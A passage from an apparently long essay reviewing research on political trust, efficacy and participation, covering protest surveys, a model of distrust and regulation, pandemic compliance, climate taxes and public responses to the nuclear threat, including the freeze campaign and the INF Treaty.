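Omar, who expects officials to do their part, could be in either the assured or the subordinate group. Ines distrusts companies, but her place in the table depends on what she thinks of the government.

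Efficacy here means believing that one can influence the government, which is different from believing that people can reduce a danger. Someone may be sure that a treaty would prevent a disaster but also sure that no politician will listen to them. Gamson would expect that person not to take part in politics, even though they aren't fatalistic about the danger.

### Early tests

Some of the first support came from Newark, New Jersey, where Jeffery Paige surveyed black residents after the 1967 riots. Distrustful people in general were no more likely than others to have rioted, but people with low trust and high efficacy were the most likely to have done so. People with medium trust and high efficacy were the most likely to have joined ordinary civil rights activities, and people with high trust and high efficacy mostly just voted. However, Paige measured efficacy by political knowledge, and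 a well-informed person can still feel powerless.

Abravanel and Busch (1975), in *Political Competence, Political Trust, and Action Orientations of University Students*, asked about efficacy more directly. In spring 1972 they sent a questionnaire to students at three universities around Cleveland, and 661 replied. It asked how they would try to stop Congress from passing a harmful or unjust law, and what they would do if that failed. Only 5% initially proposed demonstrations or other unconventional methods, but another 20% said they would use them if their first attempt failed.

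Efficacy predicted whether students had a plan, and trust in government predicted what kind of plan they had. In pairs of students who differed in both trust and choice of method, the less trusting student chose the less conventional method about 75% of the time, where 50% would mean no relation. Trust was only weakly related to having a full plan, at 55% on the same measure. As Gamson predicted, unconventional plans were most common among students who distrusted the government and were confident that they would act.

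Almost half of the students (48%) said they would probably try to stop the law even though they thought success unlikely. That counts against HINDER's second premise, that people act against a danger only if they believe action works, although it is easy to promise action in a questionnaire. Students are also an unusual group. Richard Cole analysed a national American survey from 1970 and found that efficacy, trust and other factors together explained less of people's sympathy for unconventional tactics than he had expected.

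### Voting and protest in Europe

*A Comparative Analysis of the Relation between Political Trust and Forms of Political Participation* (Hooghe and Marien, 2012) was a much larger test, based on 2006 European Social Survey interviews with about 40,000 people in 25 countries. People rated their trust in parliament, politicians, parties, the legal system and the police from 0 to 10, and Hooghe and Marien combined the ratings into one measure. They separately analysed voting, participation through official channels (such as joining a party or contacting an official), and protest, which included petitions and boycotts as well as demonstrations.

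People with more trust were more likely to vote and use official channels, and less likely to protest. The table converts these results into the chances of doing each for two people who differ only in their trust scores, 7 and 2. It assumes that the combined measure also runs from 0 to 10, and the chances for the more trusting person are invented starting points.

| | Trust of 7 | Trust of 2 |
|---|---|---|
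| Voting | 80% | 65% |
| Official channels | 20% | 17% |
| Protest | 30% | 35% |

Distrust is associated with much less voting and slightly more protest. This weakens the hope that public suspicion will force a government to control a dangerous technology, because politicians have more reason to fear voters than people who have stopped voting. Hooghe and Marien also point out that nobody had shown that petitions and demonstrations routinely influence decisions.

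Gamson's hypothesis also implies that distrust should increase protest more among people who feel politically capable than among those who don't. Hooghe and Marien found no reliable sign of this, since the estimate leaned slightly in Gamson's direction but could easily be chance. Their test was indirect because the survey asked only how well people felt they could follow politics and make up their minds about it, and people who feel able to do both may well believe that the government never listens.

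The survey matches Benson and Rochon's finding that people who trust strangers protest more. The people most likely to protest in these data therefore distrust institutions but trust other people.

Braun and Hutter (2016), in *Political trust, extra-representational participation and the openness of political systems*, analysed 22 European democracies using the first five rounds of the same survey. Distrustful citizens were again more likely to protest, and the link was stronger in countries with a more open political culture, where the authorities usually try to include challengers instead of repressing them. That fits Gamson's idea, because distrust seems to mobilise people where they have some reason to expect a hearing. But a country's openness is only a rough guide to what its citizens believe about their own influence.

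### Where dissidents get their news

*Putting out Fire with Gasoline* (2013) tested the four types more directly, in an American online survey. Dissidents were more likely to protest than assureds, who preferred conventional activities. Dissidents also avoided the websites of newspapers and broadcasters and relied on talk radio and political blogs, while assureds did roughly the reverse.

This is weak evidence about the general public. The researchers recruited participants through notices on political websites, blogs and social media groups, which attract people who already care about politics. To make the types more distinct, they also dropped everyone with a middling score on trust or efficacy, including people who were merely wary of the government.

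Media habits matter because mobilised people can be wrong. Johnson, Kaye and Park (2026), in *Shouts and Whispers*, studied belief in false claims that fraud decided the 2020 American election. People who relied on mainstream media were less likely to believe the claims, while those who relied on Fox News, highly partisan websites or social media were more likely to. The link between believing the claims and relying on Fox News, other conservative media or video-based social media was stronger among dissidents. A person who distrusts officials and feels able to change things may work hard to fight a danger that doesn't exist or to block the remedy for a real one.

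### The average effect of trust

Devine (2024), in *Does Political Trust Matter?*, pooled 329 results from 61 studies, with more than 3.6 million observations. People with more political trust were slightly more likely to vote (a correlation of 0.06) and to support environmental policies (0.09), and slightly less likely to support parties that challenge the mainstream (−0.05). Trust had practically no relation to protest and similar activities (0.01).

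Devine concludes that distrustful people tend to leave politics rather than become critical and active citizens. This conflicts less with Hooghe and Marien than it seems to, because on Devine's scale their result for protest is only about −0.03 and their result for voting is about 0.10. Their sample of 40,000 people is large enough to make even such a weak link to protest statistically reliable.

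An average effect of zero is also consistent with the pattern Gamson described. Suppose that 10% of trusting people protest, and that distrust raises the figure to 15% among people who think they can influence the government and lowers it to 5% among those who don't. If the two groups are equally large, distrust will have no effect on average. Devine's analysis did not separate these two groups, so it is evidence against the claim that distrust mobilises people in general, but not against Gamson's narrower claim.

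People who trust their political leaders also protest. In *Contemporary Protest Participation*, Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans describe more than 18,000 protesters at 85 demonstrations in nine countries. Some regarded their political leaders as trustworthy and capable, others as corrupt and incapable. A march for stricter safety rules could easily include both groups.

### Does distrust come before protest?

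Most of these studies measured trust and participation at the same time, as was true of 77% of the data in Devine's review. The European survey asked people how much they currently trusted institutions and how they had participated in the past, so the participation came first. Demonstrators may lose trust when a government ignores them or the police treat them roughly, or gain it when the government gives way.

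If protesting lowers people's trust in government, surveys will exaggerate how far distrust leads to protest. If protesting raises trust, surveys will understate the effect of distrust and could miss it entirely. Abravanel and Busch found that students who had worked for a party or candidate trusted the government less than other students did. They suggested that taking part in politics may reduce trust, though they could not rule out that distrust had led these students to take part. Devine cites research in which trust and voting choices influence each other.

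Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence of whether distrust affects voting. *Stable or variable distrust* used 15 waves of a Dutch survey from 2008 to 2023. When people's trust fell in the short term, they became more likely to abstain or to vote for an anti-establishment party, whatever their usual level of trust. A stable trait, such as a suspicious personality, can't explain that change, but a scandal might both lower trust and put people off voting.

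*The influence of Political trust on the acceptance of Violence* (2025) followed Chileans from 2016 to 2019, a period that ended in mass protests. As people's political trust declined, they became less willing to accept police violence. Distrust may therefore help a protest movement even among people who never join it, by making repression more damaging to the government. This does not show that a fall in trust makes people protest. The best test would be an experiment that changed trust among randomly chosen people, but only 6% of the data in Devine's review came from experiments.

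### Sceptics and cynics

Most surveys measure only how much people trust the government, so they can't distinguish mistrustful sceptics, who check what officials do, from distrustful cynics, who assume that all officials are corrupt or useless. Gootjes and Van Der Meer base a new measure on much the same distinction, between trust that depends on how the government performs and trust that doesn't.

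Cook and Gronke (2004), in *The Skeptical American*, showed that the usual survey question about trust in government can make people seem more distrustful than they are. In a national telephone survey in spring 2002, 54% of Americans said they trusted the government to do what is right "only some of the time" or "almost never". The same people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strong distrust and an expectation that the government will do the wrong thing) to 10 (strong trust). Only 23% chose a number below 5, and another 28% chose 5, meaning they neither trusted nor distrusted the government. On the scale, people who gave the least trusting answer to the usual question ranged from firm distrust to the neutral midpoint.

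Sceptics and cynics also seem to behave differently. In a telephone survey of 416 registered voters, more sceptical people were less apathetic, while cynicism had no relation to apathy. More sceptical people were also more likely to believe that government responds to citizens, while more cynical people were less likely to believe it. In Gamson's terms, sceptics are therefore closer to the dissidents and cynics closer to the alienated. The survey was small and can't show whether scepticism leads people to become active or the reverse.

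Political cynicism may also reflect a general outlook more than a judgement about government. In *The Young and Cynical*, young Dutch people who were cynical about politics tended to be cynical in general. They also had less education and knew less about politics, either of which might keep them from taking part regardless of their cynicism.

Some researchers doubt that the distinction needs separate measures. The blog post *Trust, mistrust and distrust* argues that all three attitudes fit on a single scale, with mistrust in the middle. Even if they do, the middle of the scale deserves attention. In Newark, people with high efficacy and a medium level of trust were the most active in ordinary civil rights work. When participation peaks at medium trust, the correlation between trust and participation can be near zero even though trust matters a good deal.

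The difference between scepticism and cynicism would matter for a regulator of dangerous technology. Sceptical citizens have a reason to read its inspection reports, complain about gaps in them and vote accordingly, but cynical citizens who assume that the companies control the regulator have little reason to read the reports, because no report could change their minds.

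## Distrust of institutions, obedience to rules and the demand for them

People who think officials are corrupt often want more rules, at least when the rules apply to others. But they are less willing to follow official instructions or pay for costly policies, so distrust can help a rule pass and then make it less likely to work.

### Why distrustful people vote for corrupt regulators

Aghion and colleagues built their model to explain why people with bad governments ask for more government. It has four steps:

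1. Families bring up their children to be civic or uncivic.
2. Each adult either does routine work, which adds nothing to output, or becomes an entrepreneur, who adds between 0 and 1. Uncivic entrepreneurs also harm everyone else, for instance by polluting. The harm, e, is larger than the most that any entrepreneur can produce.
3. The community votes either to let anybody start a business or to require an official's permission.
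4. Officials come from the same population and can't tell civic entrepreneurs from uncivic ones. Civic officials turn everybody away to be safe, while uncivic officials sell permits. The most profitable bribe is 0.5, so only uncivic entrepreneurs who produce more than that will pay it. Civic entrepreneurs refuse to pay.

Let u be the share of people who are uncivic. If entry is free, everybody starts a business. Average output is 0.5 and the average harm is ue, which leaves 0.5 − ue per person. Under regulation, a business opens only if an uncivic entrepreneur meets an uncivic official and can afford the bribe. The chance of such a meeting is u², and half of these entrepreneurs can afford the bribe. Their businesses produce 0.75 on average, which leaves (u²/2)(0.75 − e) per person. The table shows both results when e is 2.

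| Share of people who are uncivic | Result with free entry | Result with regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 100% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

Regulation is the better choice once more than about 27% of people are uncivic. If everybody is uncivic, every official is corrupt, but regulation still more than halves the loss because the bribe keeps half of the harmful businesses out. A complete ban would reduce the loss to zero, so people in such a society want even more control than they have.

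The vote also affects how families bring up their children. Under regulation, uncivic people do better because they can collect bribes as officials and buy permits as entrepreneurs. Honesty has a slight advantage without regulation, because the model assumes that civic entrepreneurs produce slightly more. A society can therefore settle into one of two stable states. In one, everybody is civic and nobody wants regulation. In the other, everybody is uncivic, distrusts everybody else with good reason, and votes for rules that corrupt officials enforce. The first state depends on the small assumed advantage for honesty, which Aghion and colleagues justify by suggesting that honest people cooperate better over time.

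### What distrustful people ask for

The finding that distrust accounts for about a third of the differences in business-entry rules fits this model. It also holds for distrust of companies and of civil servants, and when Aghion and colleagues allow for income, education and population. Distrust accounts for only 11% of the variation in labour rules, partly because Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with strict employment law.

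Distrust also predicts how much government control people say they want. About 92% of Russians favoured state control of wages in surveys from the 1990s, compared with fewer than half of people in the Nordic and English-speaking countries. Within countries, people who had no confidence in major companies scored 0.20 points higher on a ten-point question about whether the government should take more responsibility, and people who distrusted others in general scored 0.16 points higher. Those with no confidence in civil servants scored only 0.03 points higher, which could easily be chance. These differences within countries are small, but they suggest that the demand for control comes mainly from distrust of those who would be controlled, as HELP's second premise requires.

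The evidence that regulation in turn destroys trust is less direct. It comes from the former communist countries, where the state gave up most of its control over the economy in the 1990s while trust was low. The model predicts that corruption and demand for control would then rise. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought that taking a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more in those countries than in the OECD. Distrust of civil servants also rose more, but the change in distrust of other people could be due to chance. These countries were also going through an economic collapse and a change of political system, so it is hard to tell whether the changes happened for the reasons the model gives.

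The link with business-entry rules does not hold among poor countries. To explain this, Aghion and colleagues point out that some of the main exceptions are former communist countries with little regulation and high distrust, which they think have not yet settled into either stable state. They may be right, but a model is harder to refute if exceptions can be set aside as unsettled.

### From shopkeepers to catastrophes

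The number of steps needed to open a business measures how much trouble a government causes thousands of small firms, but not how much harm the steps prevent. Strict controls on a catastrophic technology would apply to far fewer firms and would have to work nearly every time.

One assumption of the model suits catastrophic risk well, because a disaster could easily cost society more than any company could earn. But the conclusion that corrupt regulation is much better than none depends on harm growing in proportion to the number of bad businesses. For example, keeping out half the polluters removes half the pollution. Suppose instead that ten reckless firms each have a 30% chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that at least one does is 97%, and keeping out five of the firms lowers it only to 83%.

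In the model, only the most productive uncivic entrepreneurs can afford the bribe. If the most capable firms are also building the most dangerous technology, bribery would let through the firms that the rule was meant to stop. Voters might still be right to prefer a corrupt regulator to none, but they would get much less protection than the shopkeepers' neighbours do.

### Trust and infections during the pandemic

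HINDER's third premise is that distrust lowers compliance with public rules. The best-known evidence from the pandemic is *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), which compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It used estimates of infections, because official counts missed many cases, and adjusted them for differences that governments can't quickly change, such as national income, altitude and the season. It then tested 28 other factors.

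Countries whose people trusted the government more had fewer infections, and so did countries whose people trusted one another more. If these links are causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 12.9% of the world's infections (margin of error 5.7% to 17.8%), and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Indices of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic did not predict infections.

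The 40% figure probably overstates the effect of trust. Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, and countries where people distrust one another also tend to have unequal incomes and corrupt governments. Either could spread the virus in other ways, for instance if poor people can't afford to stay at home. For the same reason, the two percentages can't be added together. Some of the trust surveys also date from 2020 and 2021, when people had already seen how their government was coping, which may have affected their answers. Bollyky and colleagues say their analysis was not designed to identify causes.

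It is also unclear how trust would have reduced infections. Among the richer countries, those with more of either kind of trust vaccinated more people, but the link between trust and infections already existed in the first ten months, before vaccines were available. When the researchers looked at phone data on people's movements, they reported a link only with low corruption, so the data don't clearly support the obvious explanation for that period, that trusting people stayed at home more.

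Later work supports the general finding but not the relative sizes. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, studied deaths in about 35 mostly rich countries up to mid-November 2020. A country where trust in government was 10 percentage points higher had about 75 fewer deaths per million people, compared with 45 fewer for the same difference in trust in other people, though the second figure could be due to chance. Casey also found that existing levels of social trust mattered less as the pandemic went on, and that authoritarian countries did no better than trusting ones. Within the United States, *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower death rates where social trust had been higher in surveys from 2002 to 2018.

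Other comparisons that Casey reviews have conflicting results. One found that trust in other people was associated with fewer deaths, while trust in government made no real difference. Another, of 107 countries, found that trust in government helped and trust in other people did harm. These studies compare a few dozen to a few hundred countries that differ in many ways, so the results depend heavily on which countries and which other factors the researchers include.

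### Who obeys, and whom they trust

Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems, because people in the same country live under the same government and rules. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled 67 studies with nearly 1.5 million observations. Political trust correlated with compliance at 0.11 and with vaccination, or willingness to be vaccinated, at 0.10. In each case, trust accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. Almost all the studies relied on self-reports, and people who trust the government may be keener to say they followed its advice.

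Even a weak link between trust and compliance could matter for a whole country, because infections multiply. If each infected person infects 1.1 others, 100 cases become about 260 after ten rounds of infection. If slightly better compliance lowers that number to 0.95, the 100 cases shrink to about 60. Small correlations among individuals are therefore compatible with large differences between countries, although this arithmetic doesn't show that trust caused those differences.

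Whom people trust also matters. Trust in health authorities correlated with vaccination at 0.18, compared with 0.07 for trust in the government. Compliance with other measures correlated more strongly with trust in the government (0.12), and the 0.06 for trust in health authorities could be due to chance. In the United States, people who trusted President Trump were less likely to comply or get vaccinated. Trust makes people more willing to follow a leader's advice, but this protects them only if the advice is good.

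Devine and colleagues found the link between trust and compliance only in Europe and North America. A later review, *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis (2026)*, covered 151 studies from 62 countries, and 63 of them found no link, a mixed link or a negative one. Counting studies makes a weak link look less reliable than it is, because small studies often miss weak effects. Still, the count shows that greater trust does not always go with greater compliance. The results depended partly on whether compliance was compulsory and on how researchers measured trust.

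Distrust may do the most damage to rules that rely on persuasion, so governments that few people believe may have to order what others could recommend. In a comparison of countries, Farzanegan found that public information campaigns reduced cases and deaths only where trust in government was high.

### Governments that trusted their citizens too long

In the first weeks of the pandemic, European countries where people trusted each other more were slower to act. *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) recorded how many confirmed cases up to 31 countries had when they closed schools and imposed lockdowns. A country one standard deviation higher in trust between people had 3.4 times as many cases when it closed its schools. If cases double every three days, that is a delay of about five days.

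Governments in such countries may have expected people to keep their distance without being forced to. Defenders of Sweden's decision to keep schools open made this argument. Countries with more trust in government also waited longer, perhaps because officials expected people to follow mere recommendations.

The delay shrinks to about three days when Toshkov and colleagues control for how early the virus arrived and how free each country is. It may be smaller still, because countries that test more find more cases at the same level of infection, and rich, trusting countries may have had better testing. Rich countries with effective governments also acted later, so confidence in hospitals and officials could explain some of the apparent effect of trust. But the direction of the result is still awkward for HINDER, because the governments with the most cooperative citizens seem to have treated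 that cooperation as a reason to wait.

Citizens who are sure that the government has an epidemic under control could also become complacent. Woelfert and Kunst (2020), in *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19*, describe interviews and social media posts from Singapore that fit this account. They also suggest that people who trust strangers have busier social lives, and so have more to give up by staying at home.

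Their own three studies give this idea only patchy support. On 15 March 2020, eight days before Britain's lockdown, they surveyed 301 Britons. Those who trusted other people more reported slightly less distancing (a correlation of −0.12), while trust in the government's handling of the virus made no clear difference. In the second study, of 268 Britons, people with more social trust instead intended to distance more. An experiment in this study, meant to raise political trust, had no effect on how much people distanced. The third study compared 65 countries and found that people distanced less during the first wave where political trust was higher, and that infections grew faster where social trust was higher.

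Devine and colleagues found practically no link between political trust and how dangerous people thought the virus was (0.04). If trust made people complacent by making the virus seem less dangerous, trusting people should have worried less about it. The evidence for complacency is therefore stronger for governments than for the public, but the evidence on governments comes from a single short period in Europe.

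### Who pays for climate policy

A lockdown means giving up freedom for a few weeks, but to accept a carbon tax, people must be willing to pay for decades and believe that the government will spend the money sensibly. Many economists like the tax partly because governments can return the money by cutting other taxes, but voters must trust governments to do so.

Suppose a tax would cost a household €300 a year and the government promises to cut the household's other taxes by €350. A family that believes the promise expects to gain €50. A family that sees only a 50% chance of getting the money back expects to lose €125, and would need to be about 86% confident to expect to break even. Both families may fully understand the tax and be equally worried about the climate.

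European surveys fit this reasoning. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* (2019) describes research by Malcolm Fairbrother, Ingemar Johansson Sevä and Joakim Kulin in 23 countries. About three-quarters of Europeans believed in climate change and its dangers, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. Political trust varied between countries much more than climate beliefs did. In countries with little political trust, such as Poland and Spain, even people who believed in climate change did not support higher fuel taxes. Fairbrother concludes that distrust is a more serious barrier to climate action than denial.

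This is a problem for HELP's first premise if it stands alone. People may act only on dangers they take seriously, but in Poland and Spain taking the danger seriously was not enough to win support for the tax. This fits HINDER better, though through a different mechanism. These voters may doubt that they would get anything for their money, without being fatalists about the climate or unwilling to cooperate with their neighbours.

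In a newer survey, *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?* (2025), Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin looked at that doubt more closely. They asked people in four European countries about 16 policies, including taxes, bans, regulations and subsidies, and randomly varied the policy details each person read to see how they affected support. Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) gives the sample as more than 6,000 people. In it, Fairbrother says that people with low political trust are more likely to overestimate what climate policies cost. He thinks this explains why fossil fuel taxes are so unpopular.

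The random wording can show which features of a policy people dislike, but it doesn't randomly assign their trust in politics. People who already dislike taxes may distrust the politicians who propose them, or a third factor, such as a low income, could lead to both. The link may also be modest, since Devine found that political trust is only weakly to moderately related to outcomes such as policy preferences. But averaging across policies could hide a stronger link for taxes, because people who distrust the government have less reason to object to a subsidy they would receive or a ban that applies to a company.

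The difference between taxes and other policies also helps to reconcile these surveys with the finding that distrustful people want more state control. Wage controls and permits restrict employers and entrepreneurs, whereas a fuel tax takes money from voters and gives it to officials. Piet might vote for a carbon tax because it binds everyone, but only if he trusts the government more than he trusts his neighbours. If he trusts neither, he might still support a ban on coal power stations.

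### Rules for millions and rules for a few firms

People who expect others to behave badly have more reason to demand a rule that millions must obey, and a government that expects little voluntary cooperation may impose it sooner. But distrust also means that fewer people will follow the rule willingly, and those who distrust the government will resist paying for it. In an epidemic, an early order that many people ignore could work better or worse than late advice that most people follow, depending on how fast the danger grows and how easily the authorities can enforce the order. Closing schools, for example, needs much less public cooperation than persuading people not to visit their friends.

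A rule that binds a few firms, such as nuclear operators or the developers of the largest AI models, avoids much of this problem because the public has to demand the rule but doesn't have to obey it. A few companies are also far easier to inspect than millions of homes, and heavy penalties can make a company comply even if its managers despise the regulator. Public distrust should therefore do more good and less harm here than in a pandemic. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured whether large firms obeyed safety rules.

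A safety rule may still burden citizens by raising prices or delaying useful products. Voters who distrust the government will then be more likely to think the protection isn't worth it, and a company that wants to weaken the rule can attack the regulator's honesty instead of defending its own. Ines, who blames the companies, would support the rule more dependably if she had good reason to trust the regulator.

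She might support the rule even without such grounds, just as voters in the model prefer corrupt officials to none. Her support could get the law passed, but it would not stop the richest company from buying a permit. The regulator would also need inspectors whom companies can't bribe or hire away, and it would have to publish findings that outsiders can check.

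## Public fear of nuclear war and what it changed

Since 1945 a few governments have decided how many nuclear weapons to build and test, and the public has influenced them mainly through voting and protest. Large numbers of people pressured governments twice, first in the late 1950s and early 1960s and again in the early 1980s. Treaties followed both times, but historians disagree about how much public pressure contributed to them.

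### The campaign against nuclear tests

In March 1954 an American nuclear test in the Pacific irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Women in Japan started a petition against nuclear weapons that 32 million people eventually signed. Protest then spread to many countries, as the historian Lawrence Wittner describes in *The Power of Protest* (2004). Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* lists "ban the bomb" movements in Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Australia, among others. The main American groups were the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and Women Strike for Peace.

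The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stopped testing in 1958. President Eisenhower complained that testing was "not evil" but people had come to believe it was. The pause did not last, and in 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the atmosphere. President Kennedy had asked Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, to help prepare for the treaty by meeting the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that the treaty "was achieved primarily by world opinion".

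The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the sociologist David Meyer points out in *How to Save the World* that the number of tests rose afterward. Fallout had made the danger personal because it could land on anyone. Testing underground largely removed the danger from fallout, but the weapons themselves remained.

Fear of the bomb did not always turn voters against it. In 1962, 65% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons in their own country.

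### The freeze

The second wave began in 1979, when Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, urged American peace groups to demand that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Many of the groups had wanted the United States to stop making them unilaterally. In Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg recalls telling the activists that most Americans would agree with them if they changed their demand.

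Polls proved her right, with five surveys in 1983 finding average support of 72% for a freeze and 20% opposed. Most Americans did not support a freeze by the United States alone. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* adds that they had long opposed any agreement that relied on the Soviet Union to police itself. Like Piet, most Americans would hold back if the other side did too and someone could check.

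The campaign grew quickly. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze, and on 12 June nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, the largest political rally in US history up to then. In Western Europe, where NATO planned to install new American missiles in late 1983, millions marched in 1981 and 1983, according to The Nation.

Americans also voted on the freeze in referendums in the autumn of 1982. The political scientist Austin Ranney compiled results for nine states and the District of Columbia, which are in a file in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (5 of 16)*. The freeze lost only in Arizona, with 41%, and did best in Wisconsin, with 76%. Altogether, 9.9 million of the 16.9 million people who voted on it were in favour, a clear majority at 58% but well below the 72% in the polls.

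Ranney also noticed that the issue had not drawn unusually large numbers of voters. Turnout averaged 37.6%, compared with 40.2% for all referendums of more than local interest that year. Much of that gap comes from Wisconsin, which voted in September, and without it the average is 39.1%. But in California, 7.23 million people voted on the freeze and 7.44 million on bottle deposits. In Oregon, 31,000 more people voted on self-service petrol stations than on the nuclear arms race. The order of questions on the ballot may explain such small gaps. Still, nuclear war doesn't seem to have been foremost in these voters' minds.

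### Afraid and inactive

The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies of responses to the nuclear threat in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), and returned to the subject in the article *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). On average, people in one city put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at a third, and people in another put it at a half. About 70% of Americans thought they had a poor chance of surviving one, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske calculates that people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

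A patient with those odds would normally be very upset. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war, and most did nothing about it beyond telling pollsters that they supported a freeze. They did not write to politicians, join or fund an organisation, or sign a petition.

Fiske doesn't think this was irrational. Most people paid little attention to politics of any kind and doubted, perhaps correctly, that anything they did would affect the risk of war. They mostly doubted their own influence (efficacy in Gamson's sense), not whether a freeze would help. A first-year student at Brown University who had just voted for the freeze in a campus referendum asked The Harvard Crimson, "will anyone listen?"

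A minority did act, either as antinuclear activists or as survivalists, who prepared to live through a war. Tyler and McGraw (1983), whose results Fiske reports, compared the two groups.

| | Can citizens prevent a nuclear war? | Could they survive one? | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | Yes | No | Letters, donations, protest |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Shelters, stored food, evacuation plans |
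| Most people | Doubtful | No | Support for a freeze in polls |

Suppose an activist and a survivalist both put the chance of nuclear war at 50%. The activist expects a war to kill everyone, but thinks a large movement could cut the chance of war to 40%. By her estimates, such a movement would lower her risk of death by ten percentage points, and a shelter would not lower it at all. The survivalist thinks nothing can change the chance of war, but that a shelter would cut his chance of dying in one from 90% to 30%. By his estimates, a shelter would lower his overall risk of death from 45% to 15%, and joining the movement would be a waste of time.

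Activists blamed governments for creating the risk and thought citizens could and should prevent war, while survivalists blamed historical forces. Survivalists thought war was fairly likely but did not report being worried about it.

Activists stood out for thinking about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day, and for believing that political action works. In some studies they were also more worried, angrier and less hopeless than other people. Two studies found that they thought war more likely, but a third did not. Activism may have given them confidence and kept the subject on their minds, so these comparisons can't show what made them activists.

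Other research from the time also distinguished fear from fatalism. In one preliminary survey, people who favoured disarmament were the most anxious, while those who thought war was quite possible but impossible to prevent reported little anxiety. In a 1986 analysis of American school-leavers, described in Powell's master's thesis, Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman found that frequent worry about nuclear war and despair about annihilation followed different patterns. Counting frightened people would therefore have been a poor way to estimate how many had given up.

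### The Day After

Some campaigners suspected that they were frightening people too much. *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) argued that activists had numbed many people with scare tactics and should appeal to more positive emotions. An experiment in *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* suggests that arousing fear made women more active and men less active.

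On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again after it, and published the full results in *Fallout From The Day After* (1989). After the broadcast, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

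This result supports HINDER's first premise, that pessimism lowers belief in a remedy. But it counts against the idea that people act only when they believe action works, because their intentions to act grew stronger even though that belief weakened.

The survey can't show that the film caused these changes. Many also appeared among people who hadn't watched it, perhaps because of the enormous publicity. The first American missiles were due in Western Europe at about the same time, which could have frightened people anyway. Fiske, reviewing the many studies of the film, concluded that it had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy, so the fall that Schofield and Pavelchak found may not be typical.

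The public response was modest. Some people rang an antinuclear telephone line or contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mostly to ask for information. They did not send large numbers of letters to Congress or the White House, and within weeks they were thinking about nuclear war less again. Multiple studies found that the film did not change views on arms control or defence spending. Most people already supported a nuclear freeze, and the film did not recommend any policy or suggest that political action would work. Fear appeals work best when they tell people that a particular action is effective.

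People could also draw opposite conclusions from the same fear. President Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After* before the public did and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent, according to Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*.

### Did protest change policy?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Brookings (2016), the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the end of the three-year elimination period. The dispute over what the protesters achieved centres on this treaty.

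Wittner gives the freeze campaigners most of the credit. His argument in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* starts with how seriously the White House took them. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, told Wittner that the administration saw the freeze campaign as a threat to its weapons programme and Reagan's re-election. In 1982 McFarlane gathered officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies and told each to make at least four public appearances within 30 days. That April, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

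Protest also influenced what the United States offered the Soviet Union. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would remove its medium-range missiles and the United States would not deploy its own. Several officials said later that they had expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which would clear the way for the American missiles. But Reagan and his senior advisers all linked the proposal to antinuclear feeling. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner reports that the diplomat Richard Burt told a European activist that the idea had come from the protesters' banners.

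The Soviet Union did refuse, and the United States deployed its missiles. In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to negotiate on the missiles separately from Reagan's plan for a missile defence system, which had blocked an agreement. Notes from a Politburo meeting record him calling this "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". The American secretary of state, George Shultz, thought going back on the zero option at that point would be "political dynamite".

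The historian Melvyn Leffler (2018) instead gives the leaders most of the credit, above all Gorbachev. He thinks Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons, which reassured Gorbachev, mattered more than his arms build-up. In July 1980, before the freeze had become a mass movement, Reagan reportedly told an adviser that he was running for president "to end the Cold War". A third school of historians holds that Reagan won the Cold War through military and economic pressure, and cites national security directives from 1982 and 1983. Leffler doubts this, partly because senior officials who met in November 1983 agreed that they should not try to bring down the Soviet Union.

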